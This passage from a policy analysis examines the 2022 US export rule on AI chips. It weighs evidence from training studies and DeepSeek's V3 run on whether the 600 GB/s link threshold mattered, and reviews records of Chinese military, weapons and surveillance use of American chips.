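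This supports part of the argument that could be drawn from Chhabra's remark about combining chips in large numbers. Large training runs do use fast links, but mostly within groups of eight or fewer chips, and other equipment joins those groups into a cluster. To judge how large a cluster a buyer could build, officials would also have needed to know how many chips the buyer was purchasing and what network it planned to use.

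## What measurements and real training runs show about link speed

Cutting an A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second would slow training by about 3 per cent, based on the arithmetic for a GPT-3-sized layer. A direct test would time the same training job on one type of chip while lowering its link speed in steps from above 600 gigabytes per second to below it. None of the studies below did that. Some compare NVLink with PCIe, which is about nine times slower on the A100, and others describe one cluster with one link speed.

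These studies leave little doubt that faster links speed up training. They do not show a sudden change at the rule's threshold of 600 GB/s, and DeepSeek's training of a leading model on chips with 400 GB/s of link bandwidth is strong evidence that there isn't one.

### Evidence from before the rule

When BIS wrote the rule, the most informative public study was Narayanan and colleagues' work on Megatron-LM, a program for training large language models. They ran ten models, from one with 1.7 billion parameters on 32 A100s to one with a trillion parameters on 3,072. The chips reached 44 per cent of their peak speed with the smallest model and 52 per cent with the largest. The share rose because larger models involve multiplying larger grids of numbers, which keeps each chip busier, while communication grew little relative to arithmetic.

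The researchers measured training steps, not complete training runs. They estimated from the measured speeds that training would take 34 days for GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s and 84 days for the trillion-parameter model on 3,072.

Another test compared ways of dividing a model of about 162 billion parameters among 64 A100s. Training was fastest when eight chips, the number in one server, shared each layer. Poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed. Slow links explain only part of that loss, because some of it came from sending tensor-parallel traffic over the network and some from chips sitting idle in long pipelines.

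They also compared their method with ZeRO-3, a form of data parallelism in which each chip stores only a share of the model and fetches the rest as needed. They used both methods to train a GPT-3-sized model on the same number of examples per step.

| A100s | Megatron-LM method (trillion operations per second per chip) | ZeRO-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 153 | 144 |
| 768 | 149 | 88 |
| 1,536 | 141 | 44 |

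ZeRO-3 was only 6 per cent slower than Narayanan and colleagues' method on 384 chips but less than a third as fast on 1,536. They attributed the gap to the extra traffic ZeRO-3 sends between servers. Their method keeps the heaviest traffic on NVLink, so the result suggests that fast links inside a server become more valuable as a cluster grows. That fits Chhabra's remark about combining chips in large numbers. But every A100 in the study had full-speed NVLink, so the results do not show how chips with slower NVLink would have performed.

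OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on V100s, according to its 2020 paper on the model. Narayanan and colleagues put the number of chips at roughly 10,000. A V100's NVLink carries at most 300 gigabytes per second, half the rule's later threshold of 600. Public evidence therefore existed more than two years before the rule that a developer could train one of the largest models of the time on chips far below that threshold. However, the V100 also calculates much more slowly than an A100, and a slower chip needs less bandwidth to stay busy.

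*Data-parallel distributed training of very large models beyond GPU capacity* (2018) compared V100 GPUs in two kinds of server, one that connected the GPU to the main processor with NVLink and one that used PCIe. Training a model on brain scans was almost 2.5 to 3.5 times slower with PCIe. The model did not fit in the GPU's memory, so the software kept moving data to and from the server's main memory. The test therefore shows the effect of traffic with the main processor rather than between GPUs, and the NVLink server also had faster main memory. Both set-ups were below the rule's threshold of 600 GB/s, so link speed can make a large difference even below that level.

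### A large cluster of PCIe cards

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* describes a DeepSeek cluster from 2021 with 10,000 A100s on plug-in cards. The paper reports about 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's DGX servers, in which NVLink joins all eight A100s, for half the total cost.

The plug-in version of the A100 is slower even when it works alone, so the missing 20 per cent should not be attributed to links. In DeepSeek's test of 16-bit matrix multiplication, it performed 220 trillion operations per second, 16 per cent fewer than the 263 trillion for the version in the DGX. The engineers also did not specify which training jobs the 80 per cent figure covers.

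A cleaner comparison comes from within the cluster, where DeepSeek originally connected the cards only through PCIe, then added NVLink bridges between pairs of them when it began to train large language models. Its software combined gradients across servers at 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second without the bridges and at more than 10 with them. The bridges made this operation at least 20 per cent faster on the same chips, although they do not speed up the arithmetic, which is also a large part of a training step.

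Software made a bigger difference. Nvidia's standard communication library reached only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second on the cluster without bridges, partly because the servers' main processors handled direct transfers between GPUs and network cards badly.

PCIe also fell short of its advertised speed in DeepSeek's servers. One card could send about 27 gigabytes per second to the main processor, but two cards sharing a port could send only about 37 gigabytes per second in total.

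Even so, the cluster could train language models on hundreds of chips. When DeepSeek went from 64 to 512 chips on a 13-billion-parameter model, each training step ran 6.6 times as fast. (DeepSeek reported 91 per cent efficiency, but its step times imply 82 per cent.) For a 16-billion-parameter model, 16 times as many chips gave about 12 times the speed. Both models are far smaller than GPT-3, so these results do not show that PCIe cards would have worked well for a model of that size. DeepSeek bought the bridges, which suggests that its engineers thought PCIe alone was too slow for language models.

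### How much communication slows training

*FLUX* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, tested A100s with PCIe, A100s with NVLink and H800s with NVLink. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Each training cluster had 128 chips and used tensor parallelism across groups of eight.

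Researchers found that tensor-parallel exchanges between chips took a substantial part of the running time, then wrote software to hide them. The software breaks each large multiplication into small tiles, so that a chip can send the results of one tile while it calculates the next. This hid up to 96 per cent of the communication time, and training ran up to 1.24 times as fast as with Megatron-LM. If the whole of that speedup came from hiding exchanges, the exchanges had taken at least 19 per cent of the original running time in that case.

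This supports the view that links matter, but it also shows that how much a slow link reduces performance depends on the software. An export rule limits the hardware at the time of sale, but engineers can keep improving the software for years. Those improvements are hard to make. On eight H800s, an earlier method of hiding communication sometimes made the calculation slower than no hiding at all.

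Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, obtained measurements from five commercial training jobs that used between 384 and 1,664 chips. Communication took up to 20 per cent of the time in one job and up to 55 per cent in another. In their own tests with GPT-style models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, tensor parallelism produced more than 99 per cent of the traffic. They made training up to 1.36 times as fast as with Megatron-LM's settings on the same hardware by dividing the work better.

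The commercial figures do not separate delays on links inside servers from delays on the network between them, or show how much time faster NVLink would have saved on any of these jobs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites a case with an even higher share, in which combining gradients could take more than 90 per cent of training time.

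### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 is the most direct test of the premise behind the 2022 threshold. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had weakened the H800's 64-bit arithmetic but kept the H100's speed in AI arithmetic, so the chip had more than three times the compute score that 3A090 required. It was outside the entry only because Nvidia had also cut its NVLink bandwidth from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, for a total of 528 including PCIe's 128.

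V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took 2.788 million chip-hours. The main phase accounted for 2.664 million of those, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, so it is not what the company spent to develop the model.

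The chip-hours reported for training DeepSeek's V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that the training would take about 2.5 million chip-hours. On many tests, V3 matched leading American models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

V3 needed less arithmetic because it is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters per token. DeepSeek had already trained a smaller mixture of experts on its A100 cluster, so it did not adopt the approach just to cope with the H800.

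In a later paper on hardware, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) wrote that they had avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient with "limited NVLink bandwidth". They also said they had put eight fast network cards in each server to compensate for the slower links. That may not have been much of a change, since the A100 servers in the Megatron-LM study also had one network card per chip for communication between servers.

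The technical report, published five months earlier, says instead that DeepSeek did without tensor parallelism because it had reduced the model's memory use enough not to need it. The two explanations are compatible, since slow NVLink made tensor parallelism less attractive and the memory savings let DeepSeek avoid it.

Several of V3's other features had more to do with the network between servers. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel to the right chips and back. Without any overlap, this would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. The engineers made three changes:

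- They let each token go to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then delivers it to the right chips inside.
- They wrote a pipeline schedule, DualPipe, that processes one batch while another batch's data is in transit.
- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.

An H100 cluster with the same network would have had the same bottleneck between servers, so these changes don't show how much the NVLink cut hurt DeepSeek. Communication also left less computing power for training, because DeepSeek used up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor units to handle traffic over NVLink and the network.

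DeepSeek's V3 run shows that a skilled team could train a leading model on chips with link speeds of 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek did not also train V3 on H100s for comparison, so the run does not show how many chip-hours or months of engineering full-speed links would have saved. A controlled test could measure that saving for one model and one program, but it could miss the ways a determined developer would redesign the model to suit the chip.

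Zhao and colleagues' network could have connected up to 16,384 chips, but they said they deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They did not specify the constraints or mention link speed as a reason.

### The argument in *Whack-a-Chip*

A month before DeepSeek released V3, Gupta, Walker and Reddie argued in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that the original chip-to-chip bandwidth threshold did not properly account for the models developers could train on chips below it. They made the point in one sentence, referring to a September 2023 article by two of them, and gave no measurements of link speed.

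Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on Nvidia's H20. It is a poor test of the bandwidth threshold because the H20 has the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink as the H100, though it calculates much more slowly. The H20 would have met the 2022 rule's interconnect threshold but escaped the rule because its computing speed was too low. Hunyuan-Large is better evidence for their broader claim that good software can make up for weaker hardware, while V3 supports their claim about bandwidth much more strongly.

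Gupta and colleagues also described a way to make groups of gaming cards more useful. Nvidia's driver software prevents RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly, so the data has to go through the server's main processor. In 2024 a start-up called Tiny Corp released a modified driver that removed this restriction. The data still travels over PCIe, however, so the cards remain far below the interconnect threshold.

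### The 600 figure as a boundary

Published figures suggest that clusters of H800s did not perform much worse than clusters of A100s. They should have if a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second separated chips that could be used for large-scale training from chips that could not.

| | A100 cluster (Narayanan and colleagues) | H800 cluster (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 3,072 | 2,048 |
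| NVLink per chip (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 |
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 989 |
| Speed per chip in training (trillion operations per second) | 163 | 432 |
| Speed of the whole cluster (petaflops) | 502 | 885 |

The H800 cluster did 76 per cent more arithmetic per second than the A100 cluster with a third fewer chips, although of the two chips, the 2022 rule controlled only the A100. The comparison is rough, because the models differed and DeepSeek did most of its multiplication at 8 bits, which can be up to twice as fast as 16. Even if DeepSeek's figure were halved to allow for the 8-bit arithmetic, each H800 would still have done about a third more arithmetic per second than an A100.

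The H800 also had about a fifth as much NVLink bandwidth per unit of computing speed as the A100. If slow links made fast chips unsuitable for large clusters, the H800 should have had a severe problem.

The rule's figure of 600 gigabytes per second matches the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, on the A100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists NVLink at 1,800 gigabytes per second on the later B200. The same guide advises developers never to send data between GPUs over PCIe if they have NVLink, which it describes as 28 times faster on the H100. That figure compares NVLink's speed in both directions with the one-way speed of an older version of PCIe. The H100's own PCIe connection carries 128 gigabytes per second in both directions together, so NVLink is about 7 times as fast.

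A chip's total bandwidth also doesn't fully predict how well it works in a group. *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (2019) tested six systems and found that performance could depend considerably on which of a server's GPUs a program used, because some pairs had better connections than others. If a manufacturer wires a chip with 600 gigabytes per second directly to seven others, each pair gets only about 86. With a switch, as in the DGX A100, any two chips can use the full 600, but both designs score the same under 3A090.

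Speed seems to improve gradually as links get faster. Zhao and colleagues calculated how quickly a model like V3 could generate text if communication were the only limit. They got 67 tokens per second with links of 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, and about 1,200 with links of 900. In their formula, doubling the bandwidth always halves the time per token, so there is no sudden jump at any particular bandwidth.

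A clear rule still needs a specific limit, and a limit can be useful even if it only makes training slower and more expensive. The evidence better supports a limit between PCIe, at 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, and dedicated links of 300 or more. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on chips with no more than 300, so a limit meant to keep China from training models of that size would have had to be below 300, or less than half the figure BIS chose.

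## What records show about Chinese military, weapons and surveillance uses

DeepSeek is a civilian company, but BIS justified the 2022 rule by citing what China's armed forces, weapons laboratories and police could do with advanced computing. Public records show that all three used American chips or tried to get them. But in most documented cases, the chips were far too slow to meet the compute threshold, or the buyer wanted only a few.

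### The uses BIS named

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was already using advanced computing for four kinds of work:

- designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and other advanced missiles, and analysing battlefield effects
- making military decisions, planning operations and managing logistics
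- running autonomous military systems for radar, jamming, signals intelligence (intercepting an opponent's transmissions) and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which AI helps to recognise unfamiliar signals and respond to them
- monitoring and tracking citizens

Kendler added disinformation campaigns to the list in the October briefing.

BIS gave no examples with these claims, although it did summarise why it had earlier restricted certain supercomputing centres and companies. The rest of the public evidence comes from scientific papers, procurement notices and newspaper investigations. This evidence is scarcest on radar, jamming, signals intelligence and electronic warfare, where armed forces have good reason to publish little.

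### Supercomputers and nuclear weapons

Before 2022, BIS mainly tried to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons programmes by putting particular buyers on the Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to add. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted or may act against American security or foreign policy interests. BIS published only short summaries of its reasons in the cases below, so outsiders can't check most of the facts.

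In February 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added four Chinese institutions to its Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology, which is a military university, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, according to *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). Officials believed these machines served "nuclear explosive activities" but gave no details of the work.

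Tianhe-2, which American officials linked to nuclear weapons, was then the world's fastest supercomputer, with 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi coprocessors. Its peak speed of 54.9 petaflops at 64 bits was just over half the threshold for the 2022 supercomputer control. Each Xeon Phi performed about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives a compute score of 64, far below the chip rule's threshold of 4800, so the machine contained no chip comparable to an A100.

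Newer chips would still have been very useful to Tianhe-2's builders. At the A100's ordinary 64-bit rate, about 5,700 A100s would match the peak speed of the machine's 80,000 Intel chips. That is a sensible reason to restrict fast chips but a weaker reason to test NVLink bandwidth, since communication-heavy simulations on a machine that size depend mostly on the network between servers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added five more organisations to the Entity List in June 2019. BIS wrote in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) that NUDT and two of the five, Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, were leading China's development of exascale computers. Sugon, a computer manufacturer, had publicly acknowledged military customers and uses. A research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute.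 BIS listed the other three, all chip businesses, because Sugon had a direct or indirect stake in them.

The US added seven more organisations to the Entity List in April 2021: four national supercomputing centres and three chip designers, including Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gave the same reason for all seven, that they had obtained American goods for activities that supported China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It did not specify which of these each organisation had supported.

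In the October 2022 rule, BIS tightened the restrictions on foreign-made goods for 28 organisations already on the list. It summarised its reasons for 16 of them, those listed in 2015, 2019 and 2021. Nearly all of these 16 ran or built supercomputers or designed chips. The listings are good evidence that officials had large machines in mind, as Chhabra's remark about combining many chips also suggests, but they contain nothing about how fast a chip's links had to be.

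In January 2023, The Wall Street Journal examined papers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops and maintains China's nuclear weapons and had been on the Entity List since 1997. Its researchers had published at least 34 papers that mentioned American chips over the previous decade, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of the papers concerned maintaining nuclear stockpiles. The academy had obtained the chips from resellers in China.

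One of the chips was Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 gaming card, according to The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023). It performs about 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives it a compute score of roughly 360. The Journal found no sign that the academy had acquired current-generation chips in the previous two years. Its investigation is strong evidence that a nuclear weapons laboratory could get American chips despite a ban, but only weak evidence that the laboratory was using chips as fast as the ones BIS controlled in 2022.

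### Hypersonic missiles

The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) reported that a supercomputer with chips from Phytium, a Chinese chip designer, was simulating heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles for missile research. The supercomputer was at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in the south-western city of Mianyang. A major general runs the centre, which has been on the Entity List since 1999. Phytium designed the chips with American software, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. BIS added Phytium to the Entity List the day after the article was published.

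In papers published in 2018 and 2019, scientists at the centre said they had used Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips for their calculations, according to the full text that University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished. They did not discuss hypersonic weapons in those papers. Former American officials and Western analysts, many of whom spoke anonymously, made the link to missiles. Alchip, a Taiwanese company that completed Phytium's designs, said Phytium had signed an agreement that the chips were not for military use. TSMC said it was not aware of any of its products going to a military user in the way the newspaper described.

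Iain Boyd, an aerospace specialist at the University of Colorado, said engineers at such a centre have to analyse hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, which could take a decade without a supercomputer. Chen reports in *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* that Ye Youda, a leading scientist on a hypersonic weapon project in Mianyang, complained that the project's supercomputer had only a tenth of the speed of its American counterpart. A scientist asking for a better computer may exaggerate, but the complaint supports BIS's view that computing power limits this work.

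The work may not have needed 3A090 chips. A 64-core chip from Phytium's 2000 series performs about 0.59 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 64 bits gives a score of about 38, far below the 3A090 threshold. The supercomputer control and the Entity List were better suited to restricting a machine built from many such chips, because neither depended on the performance of a single chip.

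Computing on board a missile is a different matter again. Chinese researchers reported using Nvidia's TX2i, a small industrial module, in work on a hypersonic weapon, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The module costs a few hundred dollars and performs 1.26 trillion 32-bit operations per second:

32 × 1.26 ≈ 40,

or less than 1 per cent of the compute threshold. American export controls did not restrict it. The newspaper's account concerns a research paper, so it does not establish that any missile carries the module.

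### What the military was buying before the rule

The best public evidence on AI chips came out in mid-2022, a few months before the rule. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020, published by Chinese state-owned defence companies and units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi.

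The researchers also looked for military purchases of Chinese-designed AI chips and found none, according to Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022). This suggests that in 2020 the PLA had few good alternatives to American designs. But the records include only purchases that buyers made public, and the most sensitive purchases were probably secret.

The 24 contracts were small, averaging four chips each, and all 97 chips would fill about twelve of the eight-chip servers that developers use for AI training. Some were field-programmable gate arrays, chips that a customer can rewire after purchase. Engineers often use these to process radio and radar signals, a job that may need only one chip. CSET's records are good evidence that the PLA relied on American chips, but they contain little sign of the large clusters that would explain the interconnect threshold.

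CSET also concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence from the United States or any other country. Export controls at the time depended mostly on who the buyer was, and none of the seven suppliers that CSET identified was on an American list.

### Large civilian models

Large civilian clusters were easier to find than military ones. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained GLM-130B, a language model with 130 billion parameters, on 768 A100s between May and July 2022. That is nearly eight times as many chips as CSET found in a year of military records. The developers used tensor parallelism, which split each layer's calculations across four chips that combined their results over NVLink. DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s dates from 2021.

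GLM-130B was a research model that its developers released to the public, and training it was not a military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security was concerned that China's military could benefit later. In 2023 it wrote that the most advanced AI models could be used in target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons, unmanned combat systems and cyberattacks. In January 2025 it added Zhipu to the Entity List, saying the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

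Chinese developers did not always need A100s for work on this scale. In 2021, Huawei and its partners trained PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend 910 chips. Those chips have about half the link speed of the 3A090 threshold. But TSMC made early Ascend chips for Huawei until American restrictions stopped it in 2020, so Huawei could not rely on a steady supply.

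### Requests for Nvidia chips and DeepSeek models since 2023

Later procurement notices show more clearly how the PLA wants to use AI. Two CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick (2026), in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, drew on thousands of AI-related notices that the PLA had published over three years. These are some of the requests they described:

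| Date | What the PLA unit requested | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide V100s or A100s | Not described |
| March 2025 | A cyber training system that works with DeepSeek and other large models | Includes "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | 16 H100s, for use with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
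| July 2025 | A server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" |
| August 2025 | A system that uses a DeepSeek model | Translation, flight path analysis and image comparison |

Other notices were requests for DeepSeek models to help control groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". Together, the requests match much of BIS's 2022 list. The electromagnetic modelling may be relevant to radar, a use for which there is otherwise little public evidence.

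The amounts of hardware are again modest. Sixteen H100s would fill two servers. The exception is the supercomputer request, whose 10 million core-hours would occupy 10,000 processor cores for about six weeks. Even for that request, the unit was willing to accept the V100, which fell below both of the 2022 thresholds.

A larger collection of records comes from WireScreen, a company that sells information about Chinese businesses. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Buyers increasingly used intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing power. Some records listed servers as "domestic" although they contained American chips. Costello found that the controls had caused shortages but had not ended the trade.

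PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Nearly half of these requests were for the A100 or the A800, a version with slower chip-to-chip links. Military buyers were thus interested in a chip that the October 2022 rule had not restricted because its bandwidth was below the threshold, though the combined figure doesn't show how many requests were for the A800.

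Costello wrote that the PLA had continued to acquire controlled chips, but The Wire China cautioned that the records do not show whether the chips arrived. McFaul and Bresnick could not tell how widely the PLA uses American chips, and many of the notices they read required Chinese technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China's military "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The notices show continued demand, however, with units still asking for Nvidia products by name.

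Contract sizes are consistent with the chip counts. Nvidia's commercial partners in China won contracts averaging about $250,000 from military-linked or blacklisted buyers, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. That is roughly the price of one eight-chip A100 server, though the records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. One is direct purchase by universities and research institutions, which may also buy for civilian research.

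### Surveillance

In October 2019, BIS listed the public security bureau of Xinjiang, a region in western China, and eighteen of its local bureaus. It linked them to mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. In the same notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019), it added eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. When BIS defended the chip rule in 2023, it cited this decision as an example of China using advanced technology against its own people.

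The decision gives little detail about which chips such surveillance needs. A New York Times investigation of the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang gave more. According to the copy in SemiWiki's *China's surveillance state sucks up data*, the centre's computers had used Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016, and could process more surveillance footage in a day than one person could watch in a year. Sugon, which BIS had listed in 2019 over its military customers, built the centre. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chairs Ask CEOs of Intel and NVIDIA About Possible Involvement* records that the commission's leaders wrote to both companies about their possible involvement.

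Nvidia released the A100 in 2020. During the centre's first years, Nvidia's best data-centre chip was the V100 or something slower, so the police could analyse video on a mass scale without any chip that would have met either threshold.

Chinese companies also used American chips to develop surveillance products. According to an Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025), Nvidia posted on Chinese social media in 2022 that two surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk. Nvidia told the AP that those relationships had ended, and that it does not make surveillance systems or work with Chinese police.

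The restrictions would matter only if Chinese police suppliers lacked good substitutes. In a Brookings report on Xinjiang, Millward and Peterson (2020) found that China had no viable home-grown alternative to some Western chips and storage. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) still described advanced chips as powering the surveillance of minorities and dissidents, though it noted that China also needs them for commerce and medicine.

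### From named buyers to a type of chip

By 2022, American officials had seen restrictions on named buyers fail repeatedly. The clearest case is the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which kept buying after its 2015 listing under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University ("guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defence technology"), with four addresses that were not on the list.

The 2015 restriction stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors directly to NUDT. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS wrote that it did nothing to stop indirect sales through shell companies, and that NUDT's newer supercomputers still used the latest Xeons. That is probably too sweeping, because when NUDT upgraded Tianhe-2, it replaced the Intel coprocessors with accelerators of its own design. The restriction therefore seems to have changed what NUDT bought, or at least what it built.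 But the upgrade also nearly doubled the machine's speed, to about 100 petaflops, so the restriction failed to hold back the supercomputer even where it cut off the supply of Intel parts.

CSET compared the pursuit of military suppliers to "whack-a-mole", because new suppliers could replace any that BIS listed. It also noted that the PLA often bought finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies. Better enforcement could not solve this problem, because those institutions could legally buy American chips. For a language model, the military needs only the trained parameters, and the chips can stay in a civilian data centre.

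Military-civil fusion mattered so much to the rule because even a buyer's honest statement that it was a civilian company offered little reassurance. BIS also cited past cases in which chips designed by Chinese organisations had ended up in military use. Allen concluded that the Biden administration had given up trying to separate military from commercial customers for these chips, and saw controlling all sales to China as the only realistic way to keep the chips from the PLA.

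A few months earlier, CSET's *Silicon Twist* had recommended a similar control, agreed with allies and based on the "physical and technical characteristics" of goods going to China. It also warned that even a nationwide embargo on AI chips had serious limits and might harm American interests. BIS has not said whether the paper influenced the rule.

The failure of buyer-based controls explains well why BIS wrote a test for chips and applied it to all of China. It may also have made a second threshold more attractive, though it does not directly explain why BIS added one. A countrywide control also affects game studios, hospitals and online shops, so officials had more reason to limit it to the chips that worried them most.

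### The older-chips objection

In comments on the rule, one critic argued that China's military systems rely mainly on older, less sophisticated chips made in China, which American controls would hardly affect. The critic added that if the military needed advanced chips for AI, Chinese companies could probably develop them, though more slowly and at significant cost.

The Bureau of Industry and Security partly accepted this in October 2023, replying that some Chinese weapons might not use the most advanced chips. But it called those chips "critical" for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design new weapons, without giving examples.

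The public evidence supports the reply better for weapons design than for the weapons themselves. Reports connect only one chip, the cheap TX2i, with equipment on board a hypersonic weapon. Boyd explained that a faster computer lets engineers test more shapes and conditions before they build anything. But the documented design computers used Intel, Phytium or older Nvidia chips, all well below the rule's threshold of 4800.

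BIS and the critic partly disagree about what counts as "advanced". Phytium's chips were slow by the standard of 3A090, but making them required one of TSMC's modern factories. The October package also restricted chipmaking equipment and foreign manufacturing for organisations such as Phytium, so BIS's reply justifies the package as a whole better than it justifies the thresholds in 3A090. The critic's argument is also incomplete, because the critic discusses the chips inside today's weapons but says little about planning, intelligence or cyber operations, for which the PLA was soon requesting language models.

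China's government rejects the American case as a whole. After the April 2021 listings, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused the United States of abusing its power to preserve a "technological monopoly and hegemony" and said containment would only strengthen China's determination to innovate independently. The ministry repeated the accusation after the October 2022 rule, and in December China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization. In the remarks The Washington Post quoted, Zhao did not address the reported link between Phytium and hypersonic research.

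### Which uses needed chips that met both thresholds

The uses on BIS's list need very different amounts of hardware. The table compares them with the 2022 test, based on the evidence above and how engineers usually divide each kind of work.

| Use | Typical hardware | Fit with the joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Training large AI models for later military use | Hundreds or thousands of chips working closely together | Good, though the test missed chips with slightly slower links |
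| Simulating nuclear explosions | A large machine, often with 64-bit arithmetic | Partial |
| Simulating hypersonic flight | Many separate runs on a large machine | Partial |
| Running language models for planning, translation or cyber operations | One or a few servers | Partial |
| Radar, jamming and electronic warfare in the field | A few chips with limited power and space | Poor |
| Guidance on board a missile | One small module | Poor |
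| Recognising faces, cars or ways of walking | Many chips that can work separately | Poor |

Surveillance is the hardest use to connect with the interconnect threshold. A data centre may analyse thousands of video streams at once, but each stream can be handled by one chip without exchanging data with the others. Face recognition models are also small enough to fit on a single chip, so developers can train them with data parallelism over PCIe. The joint test left unrestricted two chips that would have suited this work, Alibaba's Hanguang 800 and the RTX 4090. A threshold on computing speed alone would have served BIS better if its main aim had been to stop surveillance.

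The same applies to much of the hypersonic research. An engineer with a thousand flight conditions to test can give each one to a different group of chips, and the groups need not communicate until the results are in. Fast links help when a single detailed simulation needs several chips, but the number of chips matters more for finishing all the simulations.

Language models depend on chip-to-chip links when they are too large for one chip. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs at least two 80-gigabyte A100s, while a model with 32 billion fits on one. The PLA laboratory named both sizes when it requested 16 H100s. NVLink would make the larger model answer faster, but a unit with only a few users could accept slower replies. The joint test would have covered the H100s in that request, but not the H20s in the July 2025 request or any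 A800.

Fast links between chips matter most in training, and BIS's concern about military-civil fusion gave it a reason to care about civilian training runs. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA was seeking commercial models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, and argued that limiting those companies' access to chips would eventually limit the military too. By that reasoning, it made sense to target training chips with a joint test of speed and bandwidth, but the test did not cover the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3.

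## What later US decisions suggest about the 2022 reasoning

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by offering China chips with slower links. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. In 2023 it added the H800, which DeepSeek later used to train V3. Neither chip came under 3A090. BIS removed the interconnect threshold a year after the rule.

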